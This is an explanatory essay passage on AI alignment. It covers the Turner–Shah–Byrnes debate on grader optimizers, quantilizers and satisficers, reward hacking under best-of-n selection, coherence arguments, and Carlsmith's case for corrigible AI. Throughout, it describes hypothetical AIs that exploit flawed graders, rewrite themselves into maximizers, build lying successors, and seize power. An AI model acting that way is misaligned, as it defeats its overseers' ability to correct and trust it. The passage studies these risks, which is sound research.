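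Not every imperfection in an AI's values is tolerable. Turner expects that a superintelligence would kill people if it mainly valued paperclips and did not care about people. But he thinks an AI could serve several values at once, so one that cared strongly about both people and paperclips would protect people while making paperclips. A weak concern for people might not last, though. An AI might remove that concern if it conflicted with its other values, just as someone who avoids spiders may decide the fear is silly and go to therapy to get rid of it.

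The argument also works only if the agent rarely generates seriously misleading plans. Turner sketches a program that starts with an empty plan, uses a model to generate five possible changes, and adopts the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The program checks far fewer plans than an exhaustive search would, and most changes will probably be ordinary. Still, each round favors changes whose predicted diamond count is too high, so errors could accumulate over a long run.

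The agent must also foresee when its own thinking might mislead it. Suppose a diamond-seeking AI could look for manufacturing methods by simulating a hostile superintelligence. It might predict that the simulated mind would trick it into approving a useless plan. Since this would lead to fewer diamonds, the AI would avoid running the simulation. Turner believes that capable agents would learn to avoid such traps whichever of many different goals they had, because falling into them would interfere with almost any goal.

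Turner claims only that such agents would make fewer and smaller errors, because they are not trying to make them. One commenter imagined that the son who values hard work reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. Turner agreed that the boy could make a mistake like this. He also thinks that one value can mislead another, as when a desire for luxury leads someone to buy a golden laptop by persuading themselves that the purchase will help the economy.

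### Shah's reply: both designs can go wrong

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that any AI that can do very useful things must carry out plans that some process has strongly selected. Very few possible sequences of actions would produce a working diamond factory, for example. If an agent considers only two or three plans, something must have selected those plans in advance, such as the training of the network that proposed them. Considering fewer plans therefore does not by itself make an agent safe. Developers would still need a reason to expect the process to select for good outcomes and not for something slightly different.

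Shah thought Turner had compared a flawed version of one design with a perfect version of the other. A grader optimizer may trick its grader, but an agent with its own values can also fail, because it may have the wrong ones. He imagined a son who learned to value difficult work instead of working hard, and kept enrolling in harder courses while his grades got worse. A grader with some errors could also be safe if the agent couldn't exploit them, just as imperfect values can be good enough.

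Turner answered that imperfections in a grader differ from imperfections in an agent's values. A grader optimizer uses its intelligence against the grader, so one badly overrated plan can ruin everything. An agent that holds values uses its intelligence to serve them, and it can lose a small part of a value and continue much as before.

Shah's objection was that the AI could learn the wrong value, rather than lose a small part of the right one. During training, a developer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the AI for producing them. Or the developer might reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, which do lead to diamonds at first. Even with its values guiding the search, as Turner says, the AI could later fill the universe with clear quartz.

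Shah also doubted that wanting to avoid errors distinguishes the two designs. He described a diamond-making AI that finds a way to save energy by allowing some impurities. It runs so many factories that even a saving of 0.001 percent is valuable. It therefore has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond. Its search for efficiency puts pressure on its concept of a diamond, so it must make that concept more precise. Similarly, a man who wanted only to believe that he owned diamonds might study neuroscience before altering his brain, to make sure that he would still count as believing it afterward. He would be avoiding errors by his own standards, even though the belief would be false.

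The disagreement therefore depends on what counts as an error. Turner's agent tries to avoid plans that it would regard as mistakes if it understood them fully. Developers also need to worry about plans that the agent would still endorse but people would not. Turner accepts that an AI with different values could be disastrous, but he considers this a separate problem from an agent exploiting errors in its own evaluation. He writes that if a child likes mocha and a parent likes latte, the child is not searching for drinks that the parent will dislike. This example does not show that a difference in values stays small when an AI can reshape the world.

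In a longer reply written after talking with Turner, Shah said he wanted to use a reliable grader to oversee training. He did not propose to build a grader optimizer deliberately, but he thought it would be acceptable if the AI ended up optimizing for that grader's output. A good grader would see the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and would reject plans that made the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match. Shah thought developers would need similar precautions to give an AI good values of its own.

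Turner strongly disagreed, but he put off a full answer until they had settled whether Shah counted his sketch of a diamond-seeking program as a grader optimizer. If Shah did, Turner did not think that kind of grader optimizer was obviously doomed. The exchange ended without agreement on which design is safer, but they did agree that the AI systems developers build will probably have their own goals rather than aim at a grader's output. If they are right, Turner's strongest argument applies to a kind of agent that neither of them expects, and the risk depends mostly on how good the learned values are.

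### Byrnes's reply: graders need not be simple

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, thought Turner's objection applied mainly to simple graders. It is most convincing if the grader never changes, judges plans only by their results and faces an enormous range of strange plans. Another grader might learn from experience and reject a plan for seeming sketchy, even if its predicted results were excellent. It might also rate plans by comparing them with a billion familiar patterns. Such a grader would still work if it lost a few patterns, just as the candy lover could lose a response or two, so shards are not unique in tolerating small faults.

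Byrnes also thought that Turner's comparison left out the programmer. A grader asked to look for diamonds may have a different idea of a diamond than the programmer does, and so may an AI that values diamonds directly. In both cases, the programmer might see an AI exploiting a loophole, but the AI that valued diamonds directly would think it had found a clever new way to make them. The conflict seems to disappear only because the description no longer mentions the programmer.

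After talking further with Byrnes, Turner concluded that his own unclear writing had caused their apparent disagreement. He added a note explaining that he objected to agents whose main or only aim is a high output from a grader, not to every agent that contains one. This resolved the question about graders, but the AI's idea of a diamond could still differ from the programmer's, which was also Shah's main concern.

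Byrnes later made the distinction in terms of feelings. People generally do what feels like a good idea, which is almost true by definition, but only some make that feeling their goal and do whatever will produce it. Turner replied that he had kept expecting to find a disagreement but hadn't found one.

### Choosing among many plans

An agent can also favor its own errors without intending to. One commenter observed that searching more widely for plans makes him more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to find one that fools him. He asked whether a person who considered enough plans would in effect become a grader optimizer. Turner said no, because that person would still be searching for a good plan and not for a high rating. If someone offered him the plan he would rate highest of all possible plans, he might be curious about it but would not be eager to carry it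 out.

This addresses the agent's motives, but selection can favor errors whatever the motive, as it does when someone keeps the highest-scoring of 100,000 faces. An agent that recognizes most misleading plans is still likely to choose one if it considers enough plans. Suppose one plan in a million misleads the agent and gets the highest rating, and the agent recognizes and rejects 99 percent of such plans. Even if it sincerely wants diamonds, it has a 1 percent chance of choosing a misleading plan if it considers a million plans, and a 63 percent chance if it considers 100 million.

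A careful agent could respond by limiting its search. Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, suggested that an agent might evaluate the policy of searching as widely as possible and doing whatever it rates highest. If it knew that its judgment was fallible, it would expect that policy to lead to a bad plan and would reject it. This requires the agent to know roughly when its judgment fails, and it protects only against plans that are bad by the agent's own standards. It would not stop an AI that had learned to value clear quartz from filling the universe with it.

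Turner also considered whether greater intelligence would bring the problem back, since a smarter agent implicitly considers more options. He argued that an AI that wanted diamonds would not want to become smarter in a way that led it to deceive itself, because it would then make fewer diamonds. Shah was less confident that an agent would manage this. He suspected that several people would carelessly destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains.

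## Satisficers, quantilizers and other limited optimizers

An agent that knows its judgment is unreliable might limit its own search. A developer who can't count on that could build a limit into how the agent chooses. The oldest such idea is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. He argued in the 1950s that people often do this because they seldom have enough time or information to find the best option.

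### What a threshold leaves open

A person selling a house can satisfice by setting a minimum price and accepting the first offer that meets it. This is fairly safe because offers arrive one at a time, mostly from ordinary buyers. A powerful AI might find thousands of acceptable plans at once, and a threshold gives it no reason to prefer an ordinary one.

Suppose the satisficing tutor needs a class average of 70 percent. Weekly practice would produce an average of 72 percent and stealing the exam papers would produce 95 percent, so either plan is acceptable. If practice produced 68 percent, only theft would be acceptable.

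A commenter on Ryan Carey's 2019 essay *When to use quantilization* described a similar case in which a school pays teachers a fixed bonus if they reach a certain test score. Good teachers who care about their pupils would have little reason to teach to the test, because they expect to reach the score anyway, but bad teachers would still do it to improve their chances. A threshold therefore helps most when an agent can easily meet it honestly.

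A satisficer might also turn itself into a maximizer, as Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His example is an AI that wants the expected number of paperclips to be at least nine, which it achieves once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten. If the AI can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to meet this target, because a maximizer can expect to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer unless others punish it for being a maximizer. The AI could also build a separate maximizer, which might keep making paperclips after the original AI had met its target.

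One commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. Becoming a maximizer would raise it to nine, because she would then hold out for ten. Another commenter pointed out that she could instead commit to a whole strategy in advance. She wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but she would still act like a maximizer.

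Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, but it has no reason to avoid changing either, since both choices are acceptable to it. Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer may find building a maximizer acceptable, not that it will usually choose to build one. An AI that took the first acceptable plan it thought of would build a maximizer only if it thought of that early.

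### Values that a little can satisfy

Satisficing is a way of choosing, while satiable values are values that a modest amount of resources can almost fully satisfy. An agent with satiable values might still be a maximizer, but it would have little to gain from taking more resources.

Suppose an AI values *r* units of resources at *r*/(*r* + 1). With 99 units, it has 99 percent of the maximum possible value. It would risk losing everything to get a million units only if its chance of success were above 99 percent. If it valued every unit equally, a chance of about 0.01 percent would be enough.

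This protection depends on the AI trusting people to let it keep its 99 units. If it thought they were only 50 percent likely to do so, it would be willing to attempt a takeover at about even odds. The protection also depends on takeover being risky, because an agent that could safely take everything would do so even for a tiny gain. Armstrong noted that an agent with a limit on its utility might keep recounting its paperclips, since it could always become slightly more certain of having enough.

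Developers could make use of an AI's satiable values by giving it things it wants that are easy to provide, such as a high score on each task, as long as they don't catch it undermining them. But if the AI also has a preference that no modest amount can satisfy, that preference may guide more of its behavior once the others are satisfied.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer addresses the question that satisficing leaves open, which is how to choose among acceptable options. It uses a trusted distribution, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work by the institute that employed her, describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It chooses as follows:

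1. Rank the actions in the trusted distribution by expected score.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together account for a fraction *q* of the probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions in that distribution.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Let c(a) be a cost that the score leaves out, which is never negative. The proof has three steps:

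1. An action above the cutoff has Q(a) = γ(a)/*q*, because the kept actions originally had a total probability of *q* and must now add up to 1. An action at the cutoff may get less, and an action below it gets zero.
2. So Q(a) is at most γ(a)/*q* for every action.
3. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution.

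With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of sampling from the base distribution. The same limit applies to the probability of any event, so a catastrophe with a base probability of one in a million has a probability of at most one in 10,000. The limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which actions are dangerous or how badly the score overrates them.

Suppose tutors use an ordinary plan 90 percent of the time, a better plan almost 10 percent of the time, and theft one time in a million. The plans produce average marks of 60, 70 and 95, respectively.

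| *q* | Ordinary plan | Better plan | Theft | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 1 in a million | 61.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 70.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 70.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 70.3 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | certain | 95.0 |

Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.1 provides nearly all the honest improvement. Lowering it further adds almost nothing except theft.

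A quantilizer can also avoid Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer may be a good way to meet a threshold, but MIRI points out that a quantilizer will rarely build one if the trusted distribution gives that action a low enough probability.

### Why the limit applies to every action

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the trusted distribution. But a different policy with the same divergence could make a one-in-a-million catastrophe happen 38 percent of the time. A quantilizer can't do this, because it limits how much the probability of each action can increase.

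Taylor also proved that no other policy can give a better guarantee of this kind. If a policy makes an action *t* times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution, and all the hidden cost lies in that action, the policy's expected cost is *t* times as high as under the trusted distribution. Since nobody knows where the cost lies, the guarantee depends on the largest such ratio. If a developer caps this ratio at *t*, the best policy is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*t*, which gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows and gives the rest none.

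Carey's essay uses this to criticize agents that add a bonus to their score for human-like actions and choose the action with the highest total. Such an agent still tends to settle on a single action, and that action might carry all the hidden harm.

Best-of-*n* sampling limits the ratio. Taking the best of 100 samples gives the same maximum ratio as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, but the chosen action ranks slightly lower on average, at the 99th percentile of the trusted distribution instead of the 99.5th.

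### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. But if one human plan in 1,000 were catastrophic, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could choose such a plan 10 percent of the time. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. A model that predicts people is an obvious source, but it may give too much probability to things people would never do, especially in new situations.

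The guarantee also covers only hidden costs, not the loss of hidden benefits. Suppose most tutors comfort upset pupils, which does nothing for marks, but the highest-scoring 1 percent of plans leave no time for it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would never comfort anyone. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. It suggests that this assumption about hidden effects is right for a fully general, autonomous task, whose side effects could spread very widely.

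Even if there are only hidden costs, imitation may have a better guarantee than quantilization. If human plans have an average hidden cost of 1 point, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 might have an average hidden cost of 10, so its average score would have to be at least 9 points higher to make up the difference.

Repeated decisions weaken the limit, because small risks add up. Over 10,000 decisions, raising the risk per decision from one in a million to one in 10,000 raises the overall risk from 1 to 63 percent. The problem is worse if a harmful plan takes several steps. *SPoRt* (2025), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, proves a limit on the risk from a policy that can raise each action's probability above a base policy's by at most a set factor. The limit multiplies these factors across all the steps. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 at most doubles the probability of any action, but over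 20 steps it could make a particular sequence about a million times as likely.

A developer could apply the quantilizer to whole plans instead of single steps, so that the limit applies only once. That would require a trusted distribution over such plans, but people have few examples of the long projects a powerful AI might undertake. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty on the reward in a sequence of decisions. It gives an algorithm that finds the best policy when the world has finitely many states, and shows that finding it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

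Quantilizers have the most difficulty with tasks that people can hardly ever do. Suppose only one human research plan in a billion would cure a certain disease. To find a cure reliably, a quantilizer would need a *q* of about one in a billion. The theorem's upper limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe would then be 1,000, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The catastrophe would not necessarily happen, but the theorem would no longer limit its probability.

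Choosing at random from successful plans is safe only if most of them are harmless. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyzes. If most successful plans involve gaining power, a randomly chosen one probably will too. Sampling from a trusted distribution of human choices helps only if people rarely choose plans that gain power.

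### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple computer games, each with a flawed score. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being further to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward but earned points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating.

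He built quantilizers by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring fraction *q* of human games, with *q* ranging from 0.5 to 0.01. Agents trained to maximize the score exploited its flaws in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers on the real task. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Taylor's guarantee applied only in the pinball game.

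One likely reason is a lack of data. Carey had about 3,800 human games for the hopping robot but only 380 for pinball, so the top 1 percent was about 38 hopping robot games and four pinball games. A network that copies four games may play badly even if all four are good. The theorem assumes that the quantilizer can sample exactly from the right distribution, but a trained network only approximates it.

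The wiki page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build. A co-author of a proposal for risk-averse AIs said, in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, that training a quantilizer was an open problem. The risk-averse AIs would have diminishing returns to resources, much like the AI with satiable values, and could still maximize expected utility.

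### Aiming for a range

A satisficer accepts any result that meets a minimum, with no upper limit. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that instead aim for a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration. For example, a user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent would not try to get more fruit or the lowest possible price. Jobst Heitzig, who co-wrote the paper, works on a wider project to design AI that doesn't maximize.

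The agent first works out the range of expected totals it could achieve. Suppose it wants an expected total of 10, and an action leads with equal probability to one of two situations. In the first, it could achieve anything from 0 to 10, and in the second, anything from 10 to 20. On average, the action allows totals from 5 to 15, and 10 is halfway between them. The agent then aims for the halfway point in whichever situation it reaches, which is 5 in the first and 15 in the second, so the average is still 10.

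If the agent's preferred action would lead to too high a total, the agent sometimes takes another action that would lead to a lower one, with probabilities chosen so that the average total equals the aspiration. Dima and colleagues prove that this works whenever the aspiration is achievable, and they extend the method to several measures at once.

Many policies can meet the same aspiration, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. It might favor actions close to a default policy, or avoid situations where it could make the world very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these criteria too. They suggest making safer actions more likely without always choosing the safest.

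The upper limit gives the agent a reason not to build an ordinary maximizer, which would overshoot, but the agent might still build a machine devoted to hitting the target exactly. The guarantee also covers only the average total, so an agent that wanted ten paperclips could meet its target with a 10 percent chance of making 100 and a 90 percent chance of making none. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest preferring actions whose totals vary less.

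The method assumes that the agent has an accurate model of a finite world in which it never returns to an earlier state. In numerical experiments on randomly generated decision trees, Dima and colleagues measured how much computation the method needed, but not whether it prevented harm.

### Limits on language models and robots

Work on language models has mostly adjusted how a program chooses among sampled outputs. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, stronger selection on a flawed reward model eventually lowered the true reward. A method called soft best-of-*n* is more likely to choose higher-scoring answers but doesn't always choose the highest. With the right setting, it reached the peak true reward and avoided the later fall.

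*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the same idea on robot control, with 75 candidate actions for each choice. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8 percent of the time. Some soft settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting removed most of that gain. No setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of scoring error.

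*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-*n* but subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's usual output. This could remove strange exploits, but it would also penalize good answers that are unusual.

Two other papers draw on Simon's idea of satisficing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets thresholds for secondary goals such as harmlessness instead of maximizing them. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) does the same for the safety of a model's reasoning. It found that the share of safe responses rose sharply as the safety score approached the threshold, then leveled off at about 90 percent, leaving about 10 percent of responses above the threshold unsafe. Pushing the score higher would therefore gain little and might make the model too cautious to reason well. Neither method limits how hard the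 model optimizes its main goal, so a flaw in how developers measure that goal would remain easy to exploit.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) addresses the need for a trusted distribution by combining several models. The method draws an output from a randomly chosen model, then compares the average probability that all the models give it with the average of the lowest few. The lower the second average is relative to the first, the more likely the method is to reject the output. Suppose one of three models gives a harmful answer a 30 percent probability and the others give it zero. If the method averages the two lowest probabilities, the result is zero and it always rejects that answer. After a set number of rejections, it gives no answer. Like the pessimistic imitator that asks for help, the method gives up some usefulness for safety, and it does not protect against a fault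 that all the models share.

### What developers would give up

Limiting optimization can lower or raise the average true value of the chosen option, depending on the error in the score. In the earlier model where true value and error were both standard normal, the highest-scoring of a million options had an average true value of 3.4, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would average only 1.9. With the small heavy-tailed error, however, the highest-scoring option averaged about 0.4, while the quantilizer would average about 2.6.

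In Carey's games and the tests of softer selection, a developer who cared about real performance would want some limit on optimization even if they weren't worried about catastrophe. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) also found that letting AI agents quit risky or ambiguous tasks made them substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness. But most agents tended strongly to keep acting and needed specific instructions before they would quit.

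But the researchers in these experiments could find the best setting because they could measure the true result. A developer who sees only the score would be tempted to loosen the limit, and ordinary testing might not reveal the danger. Suppose a catastrophe has a base probability of one in a billion per task. Loosening the limit by lowering *q* from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the maximum probability from one in 10 million to one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would probably show a higher score, but would have at most a 1 percent chance of including the catastrophe.

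## Pressures that could turn weak optimizers into maximizers

A weak optimizer might not stay weak, even if its developer resists the temptation to loosen its limits. Inconsistent preferences might give it a reason to change, it might rewrite itself or build a successor, and buyers might pay for stronger agents. A few maximizers built elsewhere might also matter more than any number of weak optimizers.

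### Inconsistent preferences and money pumps

An expected utility maximizer gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and estimates how likely each outcome is under each available action. It then takes the action with the highest average utility. Coherence arguments aim to show that an agent choosing any other way can lose things it values for no gain.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. If it has an apple, it will pay, say, one cent to swap it for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It then has an apple again and is three cents poorer. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump, because a trader could repeat the cycle until the agent ran out of money.

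Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, describes an agent that accepts losing trades as following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing the trades) never does worse and sometimes does better. According to the coherence arguments, an agent that avoids all such losses must be maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky has used these arguments to predict that powerful AIs will behave like maximizers, since they would not keep throwing away resources.

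Shah objects that any behavior maximizes some utility function. An agent that lies on the ground twitching maximizes one that assigns 1 to the exact twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. So we cannot predict from the theorems alone that an AI will pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This isn't a money pump, because the traveler wanted the visit. But Grace thinks the objection shows only that coherence rules out no behavior. Coherence could still make some behavior more likely, because an agent can be internally inconsistent even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits its actions.

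Suppose a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of purchases, but if it wants the user to have money and weighed money differently each time, it has a reason to start weighing money consistently.

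Grace guesses that an agent that reforms itself will usually resemble its old self but waste less. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue balls, it might settle on 12. It would then pursue balls more effectively, so she thinks pressure toward coherence probably also pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior.

Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that people still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Attempts to fix an inconsistency can also fail. In her 2022 essay, Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges as better than pears in some choices and worse in others, so it decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers pears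 to apples and apples to bananas. A trader can still charge it for swapping a banana for an apple and the apple for a pear, then swap the pear for a banana for free. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successful repairs but doesn't know.

Carlsmith adds that the size of the losses matters. For an agent that wants to succeed in the world, charisma and energy currently seem much more useful than immunity to money pumps. He also notes that the theorems do not include time, so an agent could have consistent preferences at each moment without pursuing one goal throughout. For example, it might care at noon about not lying at noon, and at one o'clock about not lying at one o'clock.

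Even a perfectly coherent agent doesn't have to want control of everything, since a modest amount of resources might nearly satisfy it. Coherence might help an agent pursue its goals with less waste, but it would not by itself make those goals insatiable.

### What buyers will pay for

An AI without goals can do a lot of useful work, but a person has to choose the steps toward an objective and request each one. A goal-directed AI can choose the steps itself. Buyers therefore have a reason to want AIs that complete long tasks without supervision, and Carlsmith considers this incentive the most serious reason to expect AIs with long-term goals.

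Grace replies that such AIs need not be close to maximizers. She uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes toward particular goals without maximizing a utility function. Every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent to some degree, because exact maximization would take too much computation. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off is a very simple pseudo-agent, and a more sophisticated thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system much closer to a maximizer might buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

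A weak pseudo-agent makes some outcome much more likely but acts even less like a maximizer than people do. It might not look for new ways to achieve that outcome or modify itself to pursue it more consistently. Grace imagines one future in which an AI works to make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and planning strategy, but not by inventing technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because that is not how it learned to behave.

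Her economic argument is that if maximizing slightly wrong goals does great harm, coming close to maximizing them should often do smaller harms that users notice. Users will then pay for less than full maximization. Suppose a tutoring company can choose among three AI agents to find new customers, and the stronger ones attract more people but also make more misleading promises. The figures might look like this:

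| Agent | Extra revenue | Refunds and legal costs | Company's gain | Harm to others | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | $60,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Stronger | $90,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Near-maximizer | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | −$60,000 |

The company would choose the stronger agent over the near-maximizer, but the mild agent would be best overall. Grace accepts that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. As minor evidence for her view, she notes that employers often prefer workers who predictably follow rules to those who try to help in unforeseen ways.

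This argument depends on buyers seeing the harm in time. OpenAI restricted access to its model for long tasks after internal use revealed failures, which fits Grace's argument. But buyers would get no such warning from an agent that behaved well until it had a rare chance to gain a great deal of power, and they would keep paying for it until then.

Carlsmith also doubts that demand for long tasks implies demand for unlimited goals. A company may want results over several years, but it has little commercial reason to want an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. Some valuable jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behavior, may need only short-term goals. And an AI might work toward a distant result only because of its current instructions, while other copies of it follow different ones.

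### Rewriting itself or building a successor

An agent might also become a maximizer by its own choice, by tidying its habits into one consistent goal. AI Impacts lists roughly four conditions for inconsistency to change an agent from within:

1. The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it involves many preferences at once.
2. The likely losses are large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority.
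3. The losses motivate it to become consistent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, because each trade was good.
4. It is able to alter its own preferences.

A habit-driven agent may meet none of these conditions. Grace imagines a system made of a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. She thinks it could tidy a house reliably without any tendency to become more coherent. Suppose one response puts socks from the floor into a basket, and another empties the basket onto the floor whenever it is full. The robot might repeat this all day, because none of its responses is triggered by wasted effort. Its owner would notice and fix the robot, but would want a tidier house rather than a robot that maximizes tidiness.

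To turn itself into a maximizer, the robot would need the habits of noticing when its responses conflict, treating the conflict as a fault, and fixing it by adopting a general goal instead of correcting that one case. The goal would also have to be one it could always pursue further. A language model probably has some of the habits of noticing and correcting inconsistency, because people often write about doing this. It is therefore more likely than the robot to reform itself, but people who notice their inconsistencies seldom become maximizers.

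One critic of Grace's 2022 essay replied that individual repairs matter little if an AI can modify itself many times very quickly. The critic argued that such an AI will either keep returning to earlier states, which would not be very intelligent, or reach a state in which it sees no reason to keep changing. The critic expects that final state to be coherent and expects long-term goals to gain influence along the way. The latter is plausible because an agent that cares about the future has more reason to shape its future self.

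However, other agents might also see no reason to change. For example, an agent that cares about following instructions might reject a change that would make it follow them less faithfully. The critic also accepts that if AIs improve gradually, with many systems building the next ones, economic pressures such as the need for trust and reliability might favor milder agents. The argument for maximizers is stronger if a single AI rewrites itself quickly and without supervision.

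An agent can leave its own motives unchanged and still build a maximizer, as Armstrong's satisficer might. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that strongly objects to lying but builds a second AI that lies for it. He thinks developers must guard against this but sees it as one more kind of misbehavior for training to prevent. If developers can train an AI not to resist shutdown, they can plausibly also train it not to build dangerous successors.

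### A few strong maximizers among many mild systems

The world could be in danger even if most AIs remain mild. Steven Byrnes agrees with Grace that an AI need not have a zealous drive to control the universe, but he argues that the more groups build advanced AI, the more likely one of them is to build an AI with that drive. If each of 50 groups independently had a 5 percent chance of building such an AI, the chance that at least one would is 92 percent.

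The mild AIs would then have to protect people from the zealous one. Byrnes sees a tension between the claim that mild AIs are safe because they don't engage in ruthless long-term planning and the claim that they can stop a zealous AI because they are powerful and farsighted enough to anticipate its plans. An AI that people have deliberately made cautious may be less able to stop a zealous one.

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AIs would fail to defend the world in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the good AIs may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The remaining options he considers are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building out-of-control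 AGIs, or relying on friendly AIs that do not accept human correction.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains that attackers have an advantage because they need to succeed at only one weak point, while defenders have to secure many. But it considers whether defensive AI could shift the balance in important areas. One reader of Byrnes's essay expected people to be very hostile to AIs that lie, steal or refuse to cooperate, which would put an out-of-control AI at a disadvantage. Mild systems together might also have far more computing power than such an AI.

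Competition supports the argument for catastrophe more than it supports the claim that AIs in general will become maximizers, because a single maximizer is enough for catastrophe if it can overpower everyone else. If it can't, the outcome depends heavily on the number and strength of the mild systems. Competition might also change the mild systems, since their owners would have a reason to loosen the limits on them to keep up.

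### Motives that judge actions

In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that the usual argument for expecting AI takeover applies even to an AI with perfect long-term goals, since it could achieve more of them by taking control. This is one reason he prefers AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Researchers often call such AIs corrigible, which usually means they let people correct them or shut them down.

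He thinks corrigible AIs need motives that judge actions instead of outcomes. An AI with a rule against lying would refuse to tell a lie now, even if it predicted that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. An AI that wanted to minimize its lies would tell the one lie now. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions would obey an order to shut down, even though it could not follow any instructions afterward.

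Such an AI might still work toward long-term results when someone asked it to. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who works hard to save children because virtue requires it. The AI would pursue the result as part of following instructions, and would not need to want it for its own sake.

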